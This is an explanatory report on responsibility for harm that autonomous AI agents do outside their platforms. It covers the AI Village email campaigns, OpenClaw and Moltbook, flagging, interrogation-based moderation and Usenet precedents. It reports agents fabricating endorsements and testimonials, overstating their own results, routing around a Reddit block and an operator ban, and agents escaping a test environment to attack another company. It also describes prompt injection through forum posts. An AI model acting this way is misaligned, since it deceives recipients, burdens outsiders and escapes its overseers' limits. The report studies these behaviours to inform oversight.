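# Responsibility for harm that an autonomous AI agent does outside its own platform

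## Agents, platforms and the AI Village emails

An AI agent is a language model connected to software and tools that let it act in pursuit of a goal, for example by sending email, running code, filling in web forms or publishing posts. A person or organisation sets the goal and gives the agent accounts to use, and the agent then works for hours or days with little further direction. Some agents also belong to a website or project built for agents, which has its own rules, but their tools let them act outside it. An agent with a mailbox can write to anyone who has an address, and a false or unwanted message harms or inconveniences people who never joined the site and may not know it exists.

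It is hard to settle who should answer for that harm, because the people who started the agent, the companies whose services it uses and the person who opens the email each know and control different things. Unsolicited mass email is a useful example because it takes little skill to send, almost anyone can receive it, and it keeps happening. In September, Kahn (2026) asked in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* why AI agents were emailing researchers who study machine consciousness.

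### How an agent acts

A language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. It needs other software to turn that text into actions. *How the AI Village works*, by Adam Binksmith, describes one such program. Binksmith is a co-creator of the AI Village, a research project in which a group of agents share a chat room and pursue goals on the open internet. The program sends the model a prompt with basic information about its situation, a list of tools, the agent's own notes and the latest events. The model replies in a fixed format that picks one tool and specifies how to use it, for example by typing some text or clicking at certain coordinates. A server carries out the instruction, takes a screenshot and sends it back to the model with a new prompt, and the cycle repeats. Because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, the program encourages the agent about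 every forty actions to write notes on what to remember, which it then includes in all the agent's later prompts.

The email therefore leaves from the computer the agent is using, not from the company that serves the model. The goal also stays in the prompt every round, so an agent can send forty emails in a week before anyone has read the first.

### The parties

The **operator** is the person or organisation that deploys the agent, sets its goal and gives it accounts and tools. The operator can see more than any other party, including the instructions, the agent's notes and the Sent folder, and can change the goal, take back the passwords or switch the agent off. But the operator may not check, and someone who leaves an agent running overnight may first learn of an email when the recipient complains.

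The **agent software developer** writes the program that turns a model into an agent. The developer chooses the defaults, including which tools are built in, whether the program requires confirmation before sending a message, and how much it records. If the program runs on the operator's own machine, the developer ordinarily does not see what a particular agent does and cannot stop it. The developer can release a safer version, but it helps only operators who install it.

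The **model provider** serves the language model that the agent calls. Every prompt and answer passes through its systems under a paid account, so it handles the text of the email before the agent sends it. The provider can refuse a particular call, close the account or train the model to decline certain requests. It cannot see the recipient's inbox directly, and it may be unable to tell from the prompts alone whether the recipient asked to hear from the agent. There is no model provider if the operator uses their own computer to run an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download.

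An agent's **home platform** is the site or project where it is registered and whose rules apply to it. Its administrators can see what the agent posts there, and can delete the posts or suspend the account. The agent's email does not pass through the platform unless the platform also runs the agent.

The **receiving service** is the outside service that an agent's action reaches. For an email, that is the recipient's mail provider. For a code contribution, it might be GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code. A receiving service can see the sending address and the traffic to all its own users, and it can filter, reject or block. However, it can restrict an agent only on its own service. When GitHub suspended the AI Village's shared organisation account in June 2026, none of the agents could upload code there for a time, but AI Digest, the website that publishes the project,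 records that they kept doing other work on their own machines. For email, the company that hosts the agent's mailbox at the sending end can also close that mailbox.

The last party is the **recipient**, who sees one message and whatever information it includes about its origin. The recipient can delete it, complain or mark it as spam, but can't control anything at the sender's end. The recipient also can't tell from a single message whether ten or ten thousand other people received a similar one.

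### OpenClaw and Moltbook

OpenClaw is a free, open-source program for running a personal agent. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian software developer, published it as Clawdbot in November 2025, and it took its present name at the end of January 2026. The operator installs it on a home computer or a rented server, connects it to a model (a commercial one through a paid account, or an open-weight one on the same machine) and gives it orders through a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. Depending on what the operator connects, it can read and write files, run commands, control a web browser and use a mailbox. Operators can add "skills", which are folders of written instructions for particular tasks. A timer called the heartbeat activates the agent at intervals to look for things to do without a new order. The project publishes the code but does not host the agents, and it has no central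 switch to turn them all off.

Moltbook is a discussion forum for such agents. Matt Schlicht, an American entrepreneur, opened it in January 2026, and Meta bought it in March. Agents post, comment and vote in topic communities, much as people do on Reddit, and humans may read along. To join, an agent follows instructions that its operator points it to, registers through the site's programming interface and receives a key. The operator then confirms ownership from a social media account. The instructions also include returning regularly to read what is new. Moltbook thus supplies part of what its agents read, and it can moderate what they post in the forum. The agents do everything else through accounts that Moltbook did not issue and software on their operators' machines.

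The best-documented case of unwanted agent email took place in the AI Village, which divides the roles differently. Sage, an American non-profit, has run the Village since April 2025.

| Party | AI Village, December 2025 | OpenClaw agent with a Moltbook account |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Sage | Whoever installed the agent |
| Agent software developer | Sage | The OpenClaw project |
| Model provider | Anthropic for the Claude agents, other companies for the rest | The company the operator pays, or nobody if an open-weight model runs locally |
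| Home platform | The AI Village | Moltbook |
| Receiving service | The recipient's mail provider | The recipient's mail provider |

Sage occupies three of the five places, which makes the Village an easy case in one respect. The same organisation set the goal, wrote the software, and kept and published the transcripts. If a private person had run the same agents at home, very little of what follows would be public.

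### Autumn 2025: the charity and game emails

Each agent in the Village had its own Linux computer, internet access and a Google Workspace account, which includes Gmail. On 20 October 2025 Binksmith gave the group a new goal, to reduce global poverty as much as they could, in a message that did not mention email. The following account comes from AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025), which a Claude model wrote from the transcripts and which carries a warning about inaccuracies. The agents built a web tool that checks which welfare benefits a person can claim, and they planned to promote it on Reddit. On 28 October Reddit's network security blocked every attempt, including an attempt to register a throwaway account. One of the agents, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then called for an immediate switch to emailing non-governmental organisations, and by the end of the day the agents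 had contacted more than fifty. The next day, having received no substantive replies, they sent follow-ups that stressed a "TODAY ONLY" deadline.

A block by one receiving service had moved the campaign to a channel where no single service could refuse it.

The agents' next goal was to create a daily puzzle game, which they also promoted by email. They wrote to games journalists and podcast hosts. According to AI Digest's *Create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle*, they also wrote to schools, technology publications and healthcare organisations' wellness programmes.

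Shoshannah Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, a post that the project published on 21 November 2025, reports that four Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5) attempted to send roughly 300 emails to NGOs and games journalists within two weeks. The post originally said that the models "sent" the emails, and many later retellings keep that wording. The revised version says "attempted to send" and explains that the agents had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen messages reached a person.

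The project's own records do not agree on this. The two goal accounts give 60 to 70 emails or more for the poverty campaign and roughly 120 to 150 for the game campaign, about 200 in all. They also record few failures. Three messages bounced on 28 October, and the agents claimed 60 deliveries out of 60 for the healthcare mailings. Part of the gap may arise because some servers accept messages to nonexistent addresses and silently discard them, and a sender who counts only bounces would count those as delivered. Neither figure is from an audit, but Tekofsky's deserves more weight because it comes from a person who had reviewed the emails, while the other comes from agents reporting on their own success.

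Most of the emails contained false statements. The clearest example involves Heifer International, a hunger and poverty charity and the only NGO that answered. Two of its representatives wrote separately to two agents, and both turned the tool down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents in the group chat that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and called this "social proof". The claim grew over the following tens of emails. One message told the charity GiveDirectly that Heifer had tested the tool's loading speed, when another agent had run that test. Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool. Opus 4.1 had understood its own rejection letter and had a note of it in memory, but eventually wrote that Heifer was "deploying globally". The game emails also included fictional testimonials from teachers and invented usage figures. Tekofsky found no stated intent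 to deceive in the agents' recorded reasoning. Seven emails by Gemini 2.5 Pro were accurate, so the set-up did not make false statements inevitable.

The emails harmed Heifer as well as the people who opened them. A false endorsement was circulating among other charities under Heifer's name, and Heifer had no way to know.

### Christmas 2025: the thank-you emails

On 22 December Binksmith set ten agents the goal "do random acts of kindness". His message, reproduced in AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), asked them to perform as many acts as they could for a variety of humans by the end of the week. An act would count only if the agents got confirmation that it was appreciated. He did not tell them to write to strangers, but contacting many people was the obvious way to pursue a goal that rewarded quantity and required a human's confirmation. Within minutes the agents had divided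 up the work. Claude Haiku 4.5 would thank people in the AI community, Claude Opus 4.5 would write to maintainers of open-source software, and Gemini 3 Pro would fix bugs on GitHub.

The agents carefully confirmed that each email had been sent, which was the wrong thing to check. They followed a routine they called "Law M", in which they watched for Gmail's "Message sent" notice and then checked that the message was in the Sent folder. By Christmas Day they had one confirmed positive response, from a woman with a chair-caning business in Canada, so almost none of the messages had counted under the operator's own rule.

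The best evidence for a single email comes from *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, by the programmer and writer Simon Willison (2025). Willison could not easily find the incident in the Village's replay page, so he saved all the data that the page loads, searched it for Rob Pike's name and had a coding agent put the matching entries in order. Pike co-created the Go programming language and UTF-8, the standard way of encoding text on the web. The times below come from those entries and from the progress table that Opus 4.5 kept, converted from Pacific time where necessary.

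| 25 December 2025, UTC | What Opus 4.5 reported |
|---|---|
| 18:14 | Email sent to Anders Hejlsberg, the designer of C# and TypeScript |
| 18:28 | Email sent to Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python |
| 18:37:38 | Pike's address found and typed into the "To" field |
| 18:39:29 | Subject line typed |
| 18:42:26 | Body typed, six paragraphs long; 58 messages in the Sent folder |
| 18:43:34 | Email sent and checked; 59 messages in the Sent folder |

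Opus had found Pike's email address by adding ".patch" to the URL of one of his code changes on GitHub, which displays the author's email even if their profile hides it. Six minutes later, Opus had sent the message and was already considering candidates for the next one. No person had to approve any of these steps.

The email thanked Pike for four decades of work and was signed "Claude Opus 4.5". It included the AI Village's name, a link to the project's site and a notice that the sender was an AI system. Pike posted it on Bluesky and wrote that he could not remember the last time he had been so angry. Van Rossum replied to the agents with one word, "Stop." Dan Abramov, a programmer well known for his work on the React library, asked Opus to tell the whole village that "spamming people is not actually a 'kindness'" and to confirm that it had done so.

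AI Digest's account dates these last two complaints to 18:10 on 25 December, eighteen minutes before Opus wrote to van Rossum. That date is probably a day early, because an agent quoted beside it welcomes the complaints as support for "Adam's new policy", which Binksmith did not announce until 18:00 on the 26th.

His rule was that the agents should not email anyone who had not contacted them first. They stopped the campaign and began preparing contributions to other people's open-source projects, so at 18:37 he banned those too, along with comments on GitHub. The agents had switched to another channel within an hour of the first ban, much as they had after Reddit's block in October.

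Binksmith also replied to Willison publicly, writing that the team had not really grappled with the question because the agents had not been emailing many people until recently. In retrospect, he wrote, the change "probably should have" come sooner, when the agents began writing to organisations under the poverty goal. He expected the time recipients lost to be "pretty minimal". He defended the agents' accounts by arguing that nobody can observe how agents handle real tasks, such as running a shop, unless the agents can reach the real world. Hawking's *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’* also quotes him calling it "generally valuable and important" to observe how agents pursue open-ended goals.

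Willison argued that the fault lay in letting agents, which everyone knows make mistakes, send unsolicited email to real people with no human review. He also criticised the emails' signature, because he had seen readers direct their anger at Anthropic, which had served the model but had no part in running the experiment. He first thought a line in a prompt was a weak remedy, since Sage could have shut off the agents' Workspace accounts. He changed his mind while writing, when he realised that an agent with a browser and unrestricted internet access could register a free email account elsewhere.

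Sage later went further than the December rule. By June 2026, when Binksmith described the arrangement, agents had to submit the recipient and content of any outreach through a special tool, and staff approved only messages that should give the recipient substantial value. Replies to people who had written first needed no approval. The team built this after observing that agents often overestimated the value of their messages to humans or didn't consider it. This provides the review Willison demanded, but it still depends partly on the agents obeying an instruction to ask for approval.

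### How many Christmas emails were there?

In its summary, AI Digest reports "hundreds" of unsolicited emails. It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious Over This Appreciation Email* quotes an earlier version, in which hundreds went "to famous programmers". The project has since corrected its description of the recipients, who included teachers and craft bloggers, but has kept the number.

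Opus 4.5's Sent folder held far fewer emails, 59 after the one to Pike. That count includes any emails still in the folder from before the kindness goal began. But Opus was one of ten agents, so its folder doesn't show how many emails all ten sent.

AI Digest's account lists 35 emails on 22 December (11 from Opus, 24 from Haiku) and 57 on the 23rd (12 from Opus, 31 from Haiku and 14 from Claude Sonnet). It names nine more recipients for the 24th and 25th, including the Linux creator Linus Torvalds and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, which brings the total to 101. The account also gives running totals of 118 "verified acts" after three days and 157 on Christmas Day, but doesn't make clear whether these are for the whole group or for Haiku alone. "Hundreds" is an exaggeration if 157 is the group's total, but about right if it is Haiku's, because adding the known emails from Opus and Sonnet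 then gives 197. Some acts may not have been emails, since the agents also offered technical support and at one point celebrated having "appreciated" all nine of their teammates.

All these numbers come from the agents' own reports. AI Digest's *Request access to the AI Village dataset* warns researchers that agents misreport and advises them to check an agent's narration against the screenshots. Until someone counts the emails in the Sent folders, the safest statement is that the agents reported sending at least a hundred or so over four days, and that a total above two hundred is possible but unproven.

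### Out-of-platform harm and three routes to it

The Village emails are an instance of out-of-platform harm, which is harm to people or systems outside the agent's home platform, done by acts that the platform does not carry. Both conditions are necessary. An insulting post on Moltbook about someone who has never used Moltbook harms an outsider, but the platform carries the post and can take it down. It does not carry an email to the same person and cannot remove it. The Village case is less clear-cut because Sage's server executed every click, but it did so as agent software. The message travelled through Gmail to someone outside, and the group chat that was the agents' home platform had no part in delivering it.

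The most ordinary way for an agent to act outside its platform is through a tool its operator supplied. Sage gave each agent a mailbox, and the agents used it to send email. The same happens with other tools. In the summer of 2025, while the Village's agents were competing to sell merchandise, Claude Opus 4 promoted its shop with a stream of articles on the publishing site Telegraph that AI Digest itself calls spam. In May 2026 Willison discussed an agent that ran a café. It sent suppliers repeated emails headed "EMERGENCY" to undo its own ordering mistakes, and applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit with a sketch of a street it had never seen. He thought this much worse than an unwanted thank-you note, because other people had to do work to correct it.

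If Sage had issued no mailboxes and an agent had opened a free webmail account through its browser, the case would still belong here. An operator who gives an agent a general-purpose computer and an unrestricted internet connection has, in practice, given it access to every service that accepts new users.

Harm can also begin with content on the home platform. A Moltbook post might list a hundred addresses and urge readers to write to them. An agent that loads the post into its prompt may act on it as though its operator had asked. Security researchers call it prompt injection when someone plants text to redirect an agent like this. The post that caused the harm is then on the platform, but the emails are not. The Village had a mild version of this in its first months, when any human viewer could write in the group chat. Binksmith recalls that viewers helped the agents but also sent them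 on random quests and occasionally trolled them. The team closed the chat to the public during the summer of 2025. Content can also have this effect without being malicious or coming from a human. Sonnet 4.5's mistaken message about Heifer was an internal post of a few words, and it reappeared in dozens of emails by other agents. The email campaigns themselves did not start this way. Tekofsky states in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that both the spam and the fabricated claims arose without human prompting.

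In the remaining route, the agent leaves an environment meant to contain it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that agents OpenAI was evaluating in July 2026 got out of their test environment and attacked another AI company. In such a case, the operator has given the agent no tool for outside use and has tried to prevent all outside contact.

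A written rule is a weaker restriction than a closed environment, so an agent can break one without escaping. In a likely variation on the Christmas case, a Village agent would have read Binksmith's ban of 26 December and still emailed a stranger the next morning. It would have disobeyed its operator, but it would not have escaped from anything, because it still had a working mailbox.

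## Why community flagging misses what agents do elsewhere

A forum for agents can try to keep order as most social sites do, through community flagging, in which members mark content or accounts for review or removal. Each mark is called a flag or, on many sites, a report. Flagging can deal with a bad post on the forum, but it does not reach an email that a member sends from its own mailbox.

### From flag to sanction

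*What is a flag for?* (Crawford and Gillespie, 2014) compared the reporting tools of the large social sites of the time. Users flag a post or profile by clicking a button beside it. Vine, a short-video service, gave them no way to add a reason. YouTube offered menus and sub-menus of offences, and from 2013 it also let users give the time in the video and add up to 500 characters of explanation.

The site stores the complaint as a flag, a date and a category. Software and staff then sort the complaints and move some categories, such as sexual content involving minors, to the front of the queue. On most sites, a reviewer employed by the site or a contractor removes the item, clears it or passes it to a policy team.

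*Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023), a study of people who flag social media posts, describes much the same process nearly a decade later. Automated tools and human reviewers check the flagged items and remove posts or ban accounts if they find grounds. For many users, flagging is the only way to ask for a sanction against something the site has shown them. They may hear little afterwards. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that Facebook has an inbox for following a report's progress, while YouTube only thanks the user. PEN America's *Shouting into the Void* takes its title from how writers and journalists describe reporting abuse.

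Users can flag content, but the platform decides what to do about it. YouTube kept a heavily flagged video of Neda, an Iranian woman shot by military police during the 2009 street protests, because staff judged it newsworthy even though it broke the site's rule on violence. Crawford and Gillespie also point out that the number of flags is a poor measure of what a community thinks. Most viewers never flag anything, and a site cannot tell whether they approved, did not care or had not noticed the button. Some people flag tactically. From 2007, a group of bloggers ran "Operation Smackdown", in which supporters followed step-by-step instructions to report chosen YouTube videos as promoting terrorism.

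### Four conditions

A flag can stop someone from repeating a harmful act if four conditions hold:

- **A user of the platform sees the act.** Reporting usually requires an account. Bluesky's *com.atproto.moderation.createReport*, the technical documentation for reports on that network, requires the sender to log in, and Mastodon, another social network, has the same requirement.
- **The act is an item on the platform**, such as a post, a comment or a profile. Moderators need something they can open and read. A Bluesky report concerns an account or a stored record, and a Mastodon report must name an account and can have posts attached.
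- **The rules allow moderators to judge the act.** A reviewer who finds a post unpleasant but cannot match it to a rule has no basis for removing it.
- **The sanction takes away the ability to do it again.** Deleting a post ends its circulation on the site, and suspending an account stops it from posting there.

Some of these are less strict in practice than they look. A Mastodon report allows a comment of up to 1,000 characters, so someone with an account could name an agent's profile and describe an email the agent had sent. The moderators could not look up the email in their own records, but they could still act on the complaint if their rules covered conduct elsewhere, as some platforms' rules do.

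Suspension is also weak where new accounts are easy to create. In 2013, after the campaigner Caroline Criado-Perez received many rape threats on Twitter, the people behind the suspended accounts came back under new usernames and boasted about it.

### Four cases

The table applies the conditions to four cases, ranging from an act that happens entirely on the forum to one unrelated to it.

| Case | Does a user see it? | Is it an item on the platform? | Can moderators judge it? | Does the sanction prevent a repeat? |
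|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent posts spam on Moltbook | Yes | Yes | Yes | Until the operator opens another account |
| A Moltbook post leads a reader agent to send email | The post, but not the email | The post, but not the email | The post | It protects agents that have not yet read the post |
| AI Village agents email strangers | No, only the recipients do | No | There is nothing on the platform to review | No, because the mailbox still works |
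| A banned agent keeps its mailbox | Not what it emails | No | They have already banned it | Only on the platform |

Flagging was built for spam posts. Other members can see them, moderators can read them, and deleting them removes the whole nuisance. But in *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs (2026) found two spam campaigns on Moltbook that posted in bursts, with a peak of about 5,000 posts in one minute. No review queue can keep up with that, so limiting how often an account may post works better than flagging.

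In the example of the post that leads to emails, one agent publishes the appeal and another, probably run by a different operator, sends the emails. A member who flags the post can get it taken down, so agents that visit later will not see it. But the emails already sent remain in the recipients' inboxes. The recipients have no reason to connect them with a forum post, nor do the moderators have any reason to know about them.

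Community flagging would have failed at every step with the AI Village emails. The thank-you message to Rob Pike named the project, so he knew more than most recipients of unwanted mail. But he was not a member of the agents' group chat, and the chat did not contain the email in a form he could report. Binksmith stopped the campaign by giving the agents a new instruction, which he could do as their operator. Only barring Claude Opus 4.5 from the chat would have left it with its mailbox and a list of names.

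An agent banned from its home platform can still do most of what it did before. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) notes that the forum's members also work elsewhere, as personal assistants, coding agents and other tools, and compares their posting to a programmer's visits to the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. Tran (2026), in *Lessons from Moltbook*, lists sorting and sending email among the jobs people give such agents. An agent that Moltbook bans for spamming can therefore send its operator's newsletter the next day. If it has a browser, it may even keep reading Moltbook, which is open to human visitors.

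### Moltbook's own moderation

Moltbook seems to have opened without a report function. Willison looked at the instruction file that agents installed at launch and found commands for registering, reading posts, adding posts and comments, and creating forums. Later lists of commands add upvotes and downvotes. In *Community Safety Reports*, a feature request on GitHub, a user called compass-soul complained that there was "currently no mechanism for agents to warn each other about dangerous content", though Moltbook may have had tools that the user didn't know about. It is unclear whether the site has added a report function since.

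Moltbook had other controls. New accounts could post only once every two hours, and older ones once every half hour. An account that posted the same text twice lost access for 24 hours, and for a week if it did so again. According to SecureMolt's *Moltbook*, an unsigned and therefore rather weak source, the founder Matt Schlicht left the daily work to his own AI assistant, which deleted spam and enforced basic standards without detailed guidance. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* called the result a "content moderation speedrun", because within days the site had the spam, coordinated manipulation and identity problems of much older networks.

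All of these controls apply to activity on the forum. A limit of one post every half hour does not restrict how many emails the same agent can send.

### Would agents flag anything?

A report button is useful only if someone presses it, and the largest study of Moltbook suggests that few agents would do so unprompted. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) covers 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments collected from the site's public interface over 40 days, from 27 January to 9 March 2026. Only 1,084 of the comments, or 0.016%, had received even one downvote. On Reddit, according to the paper, downvotes typically make up 10 to 20% of all votes. The paper also reports email addresses, access keys and discussions of attack techniques in the posts, and argues that these stayed up because the site's quality filters did not work.

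The same study gives a likely reason. Moltbook directs its members through text files, one of which the agents download about every 30 minutes and follow as a checklist. The researchers compared 41 archived copies of the files and matched the six changes they found against the agents' behaviour. The agents changed their behaviour at once when Moltbook imposed a hard limit, but they ignored general advice, such as to upvote good posts or stay on topic, until it became a step in the checklist. The lack of downvotes is therefore weak evidence about what agents could notice if asked to look, but it does suggest that a report function described only in a reference document would go unused.

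Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, found some evidence that agents do warn one another about risky instructions. They took 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments by 14,490 agents from a public archive and searched the posts for words that tell a reader to do something, such as "run", "must" or "how to". They counted a post as "action-inducing" if it had at least one such word, and 7,173 posts (18.4%) did. They sorted the comments by keyword into agreement, warnings, insults and everything else. Action-inducing posts drew a larger share of warnings than other posts did, and insults were rare.

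This result is hopeful but modest. A word list cannot tell a recipe from malware, so many of the 7,173 posts must have been harmless. The archive had roughly one comment for every seven posts, most comments were neutral, and agreement was more common than warning overall. Manik and Wang also say they could not tell whether any agent carried out an instruction. A warning in the comments doesn't remove the post, so an agent that loads the post without the comments sees the instruction but not the warning.

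### How much is there to flag?

To measure how many harmful posts were being published, the AI security company 10a Labs collected 228,684 posts from about 39,500 accounts, dated between 28 January and 13 February 2026. A language model sorted the posts into benign and harmful, then by type of harm, and people checked a sample of about 400.

| 10a Labs' category | Posts | Share of all posts |
|---|---|---|
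| Benign | 186,891 | 81.72% |
| Toxic, such as insults and harassment | 8,453 | 3.7% |
| Manipulative, such as false authority or invented urgency | 29,449 | 12.88% |
| Malicious, such as scams and theft of passwords | 3,378 | 1.48% |
| Harmful, with no type assigned | 513 | 0.22% |

The headline figure of 18.28% harmful posts depends mostly on the manipulative category, where the human checkers disagreed with the model most often and which 10a Labs says may be too broad. The 1.48% figure for malicious posts is more reliable because a security expert reviewed each of them. These posts urged agents to install untrusted skills, route their traffic through strangers' servers or run commands on their operators' machines. The harmful posts appeared in ordinary discussions of trading and agent tools, so moderators could not just watch a few disreputable parts of the site.

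Those figures describe what agents could read. Their later actions are harder to observe from the forum, so an outside test is useful. Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* reports that in less than a week, more than 1,000 agent endpoints, counted as unique internet addresses in over 70 countries, answered a harmless request that the researchers had placed in Moltbook posts. Zenity sells security products for agents and has an interest in alarming results. The number of addresses may also differ from the number of agents, since one agent may use several addresses and several agents may share one, and the report's conclusion refers to hundreds of active agents. Even so, the test shows that a forum post can cause actions on other people's machines that the forum does not record.

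### Questioning the agent

If agents rarely report each other, a platform could question them itself. *Moderation by Interrogation* (Al-Lawati, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Bot-Mod, a system that interviews an agent about a post that has already passed an ordinary content filter. It considers five possible purposes: honest participation, covert advertising, promoting a political position, spam, and "elicitation" (getting other agents to reveal information or take some action).

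Bot-Mod begins with a probability for each purpose based on the text of the post. It then asks up to three questions, for example about how the agent came to write it. For each answer, a language model calculates how probable that wording would be if the agent had each of the five purposes. The system updates its estimate with this rule:

P_k(t) ∝ P_{k−1}(t) × exp(β × [L_k(t) − M_k(t)])

P_k(t) is the probability of purpose t after k answers. L_k(t) is the average log-probability of the pieces of text in the latest answer, assuming purpose t, and M_k(t) is the same average for typical answers to the same question. The researchers fitted the weight β on training data. An answer that suits a purpose better than typical answers do makes that purpose more probable. Bot-Mod flags the agent if the four bad purposes have a combined probability of at least one half when the questions end.

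The researchers tested Bot-Mod on invented agents rather than live Moltbook agents, whose true purposes nobody could verify. GPT-5 wrote the agents' instructions, and three small open-weight models used them to write posts and reply to real Moltbook posts. In the kinds of community used to calibrate the system, Bot-Mod caught 67% of the malicious items and wrongly flagged 9% of the honest ones. In six new communities, the figures were 58% and 7%. Its composite F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for missed cases, false alarms and whether it named the right purpose, was 0.736 in the first group and 0.684 in the second, higher than every other method they compared. Bot-Mod caught slightly more of the malicious agents when they were told to act innocent under questioning, because an abrupt claim of innocence did not resemble an honest participant's answers.

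More than 40% of the test items were malicious, which makes Bot-Mod's flags look more reliable than they would be on a forum with a smaller share of malicious posts. If 2% of posts on a live forum were malicious, Bot-Mod would catch about 134 of the 200 malicious posts in every 10,000 and wrongly flag about 890 others, or nearly seven harmless posts for each malicious one it caught. A human would have to check every flagged post before anyone lost an account. Elicitation, the category that includes a post asking other agents to send email, was also the hardest purpose to detect.

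A more basic limit is that Bot-Mod assesses the purpose behind a post without access to the agent's instructions or to what the agent does with its tools. An agent might discuss gardening on Moltbook in good faith while it sends five hundred unwanted emails for its operator. Bot-Mod should classify its posts as honest participation, and that classification would be correct. The moderators could ask the agent about email, but they would have only its word, and the Village's agents were unreliable in reporting their own conduct.

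### How much of this is human?

Moltbook tries to admit only agents, but its screening is poor. Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, reported in early February that some people appeared to be posing as agents. 10a Labs explains that people can get past the entry test and post through the site's programming interface, and cites an estimate that a majority of active accounts may involve human influence. Tran reports that the 1.5 million accounts registered early on belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of about 88 each.

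Agents that post without help also follow human directions. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week. Changing only the file that describes an agent's personality moved the average length of its posts and comments from 9 words to 261.

Human participation most weakens conclusions about how agents behave among themselves. Manik and Wang treat the whole archive as the work of autonomous agents, but people or scripts may have written some of the warnings they counted. The near absence of downvotes in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data may partly reflect spam programs that only post. The 10a Labs results are less affected, because an instruction to install malware is just as dangerous to an agent that reads it if a human wrote it. Zenity's test measured who responded, so it hardly matters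 who wrote the other posts, though a few of the visitors might have been curious people.

The bigger worry for flagging is that one operator can control many accounts. If a platform removed any post that collected fifty reports, a single operator with 88 accounts could remove any post he chose, whereas the bloggers of Operation Smackdown had to recruit supporters to get posts removed.

### What flagging can catch

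Flagging is most useful on an agent forum for catching instructions before other agents act on them. A post with instructions to email a hundred strangers is harmless until an agent loads it, so moderators have some time to remove it. OpenClaw agents check in every 30 minutes by default. If their timers are evenly spread and each agent loads the newest posts when it visits, a post that stays up for five minutes reaches about a sixth of them, and one that stays up for half an hour reaches all of them. The median first comment in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data arrived after 55 seconds, so an agent can flag a post early enough to protect most of the others.

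Removing one account could also help a great deal. Tran cites an assessment that counted 506 prompt injections in Moltbook's first 72 hours, and reports that researchers traced most of the injection activity they observed to a single actor. The compass-soul proposal would go further by having the site automatically clean up flagged content so that agents no longer take in the dangerous text. Moltbook could make the reports more likely by adding a step to the checklist its agents already follow, and none of these measures would require it to see anyone's email.

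This is a good argument for giving Moltbook a report function, if it still lacks one, but flagging a post protects only agents that have not yet read it. OpenClaw keeps notes between sessions, and deleting a post from Moltbook does not delete what an agent has copied into its notes. Platformer quotes a warning from the security company Palo Alto Networks that an attacker can plant fragments that look harmless individually, which the agent later combines into an instruction. The posts that contained the fragments may be gone by the time the agent combines them.

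Early removal also depends on the post looking dangerous. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 had posted its false claim about the charity Heifer on Moltbook, other members would have seen a cheerful progress report. Only someone who had read Heifer's letter could have known the claim was false.

Often there is no harmful post to flag. The Village's Christmas emails began with an operator's request for random acts of kindness. If a member had flagged that request, any sensible reviewer would have cleared it. The harm came from how the agents carried it out, in messages that only the recipients could judge. Recipients can mark such messages as spam, but that sends the complaint to their own mail provider, not to the agents' platform.

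## How one network can hold another to account

A complaint about an agent's email can prevent the agent from sending more only if it reaches someone at the sending end. Network administrators had this problem with human spammers decades before AI agents had email accounts. They learned to send complaints to the network that the abuse came from, and to refuse that network's traffic if it ignored them.

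Most of these arrangements were designed to deal with senders of thousands or millions of nearly identical messages. An agent can be much less conspicuous. It might send forty emails in a week, each written for its recipient, from a mailbox on a domain with a good record, which is close to what Claude Opus 4.5 did at Christmas 2025.

### Usenet's death penalty

Usenet is a network of discussion groups that dates from around 1980. A user posts a message through a server, usually an internet provider's, which passes copies to neighbouring servers until the message has spread across the network. Nobody owns Usenet, so nobody can expel a spammer from it. But in the 1990s, administrators began to act together against providers that tolerated spam, in what they called the Usenet Death Penalty.

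In the active form of the penalty, volunteers run a program called a cancelbot, which finds messages from the offending provider and issues an order to delete each one. Servers that honour these orders then remove their copies. In the passive form, servers do not pass the messages on. Organisers were supposed to contact the provider first, give it several chances to fix the problem and announce the penalty in advance.

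On 1 August 1997 a group of administrators imposed the penalty on UUNET, one of the largest American providers. Reuters' *SPAMMING LEADS TO UUNET 'DEATH PENALTY'* (1997) quotes their announcement that "all traffic coming from these sources" would be cancelled until further notice. According to Tech Monitor, the group claimed that between a third and a half of recent Usenet spam had come through UUNET. On 6 August UUNET (1997) told its customers that it had strengthened its policy on spam, but said the group had "mistakenly accused" it of ignoring complaints.

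The group lifted the penalty after less than a week. In *Vigilantes Grant UUNET Stay of Execution* (1997), its spokesman, Dennis McClain-Furmansky, credits the fall in UUNET's spam partly to UUNET's own action. He also mentions restraint by its customers, heavier filtering at other sites and spammers moving to other providers. Spam sent through another provider still counts toward the total, so the case is better evidence that the penalty could change a provider's policy than that it reduced spam overall.

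Sometimes the threat of a penalty was enough. In January 2000 activists set a date to start deleting Usenet posts that came from Excite@Home, a cable internet provider. Spammers were posting through badly configured software on its customers' home computers, presumably without most of those customers knowing. Internet News' *Usenet Death Penalty Called for @Home* reported that tens of thousands of servers would process the deletions, although AOL and EarthLink did not honour such orders and would keep showing the posts. The company began scanning for the badly configured software, and the activists called off the penalty the day before it was due to start. Early estimates in The Register (2000) put the spam at a tenth of its level a week earlier.

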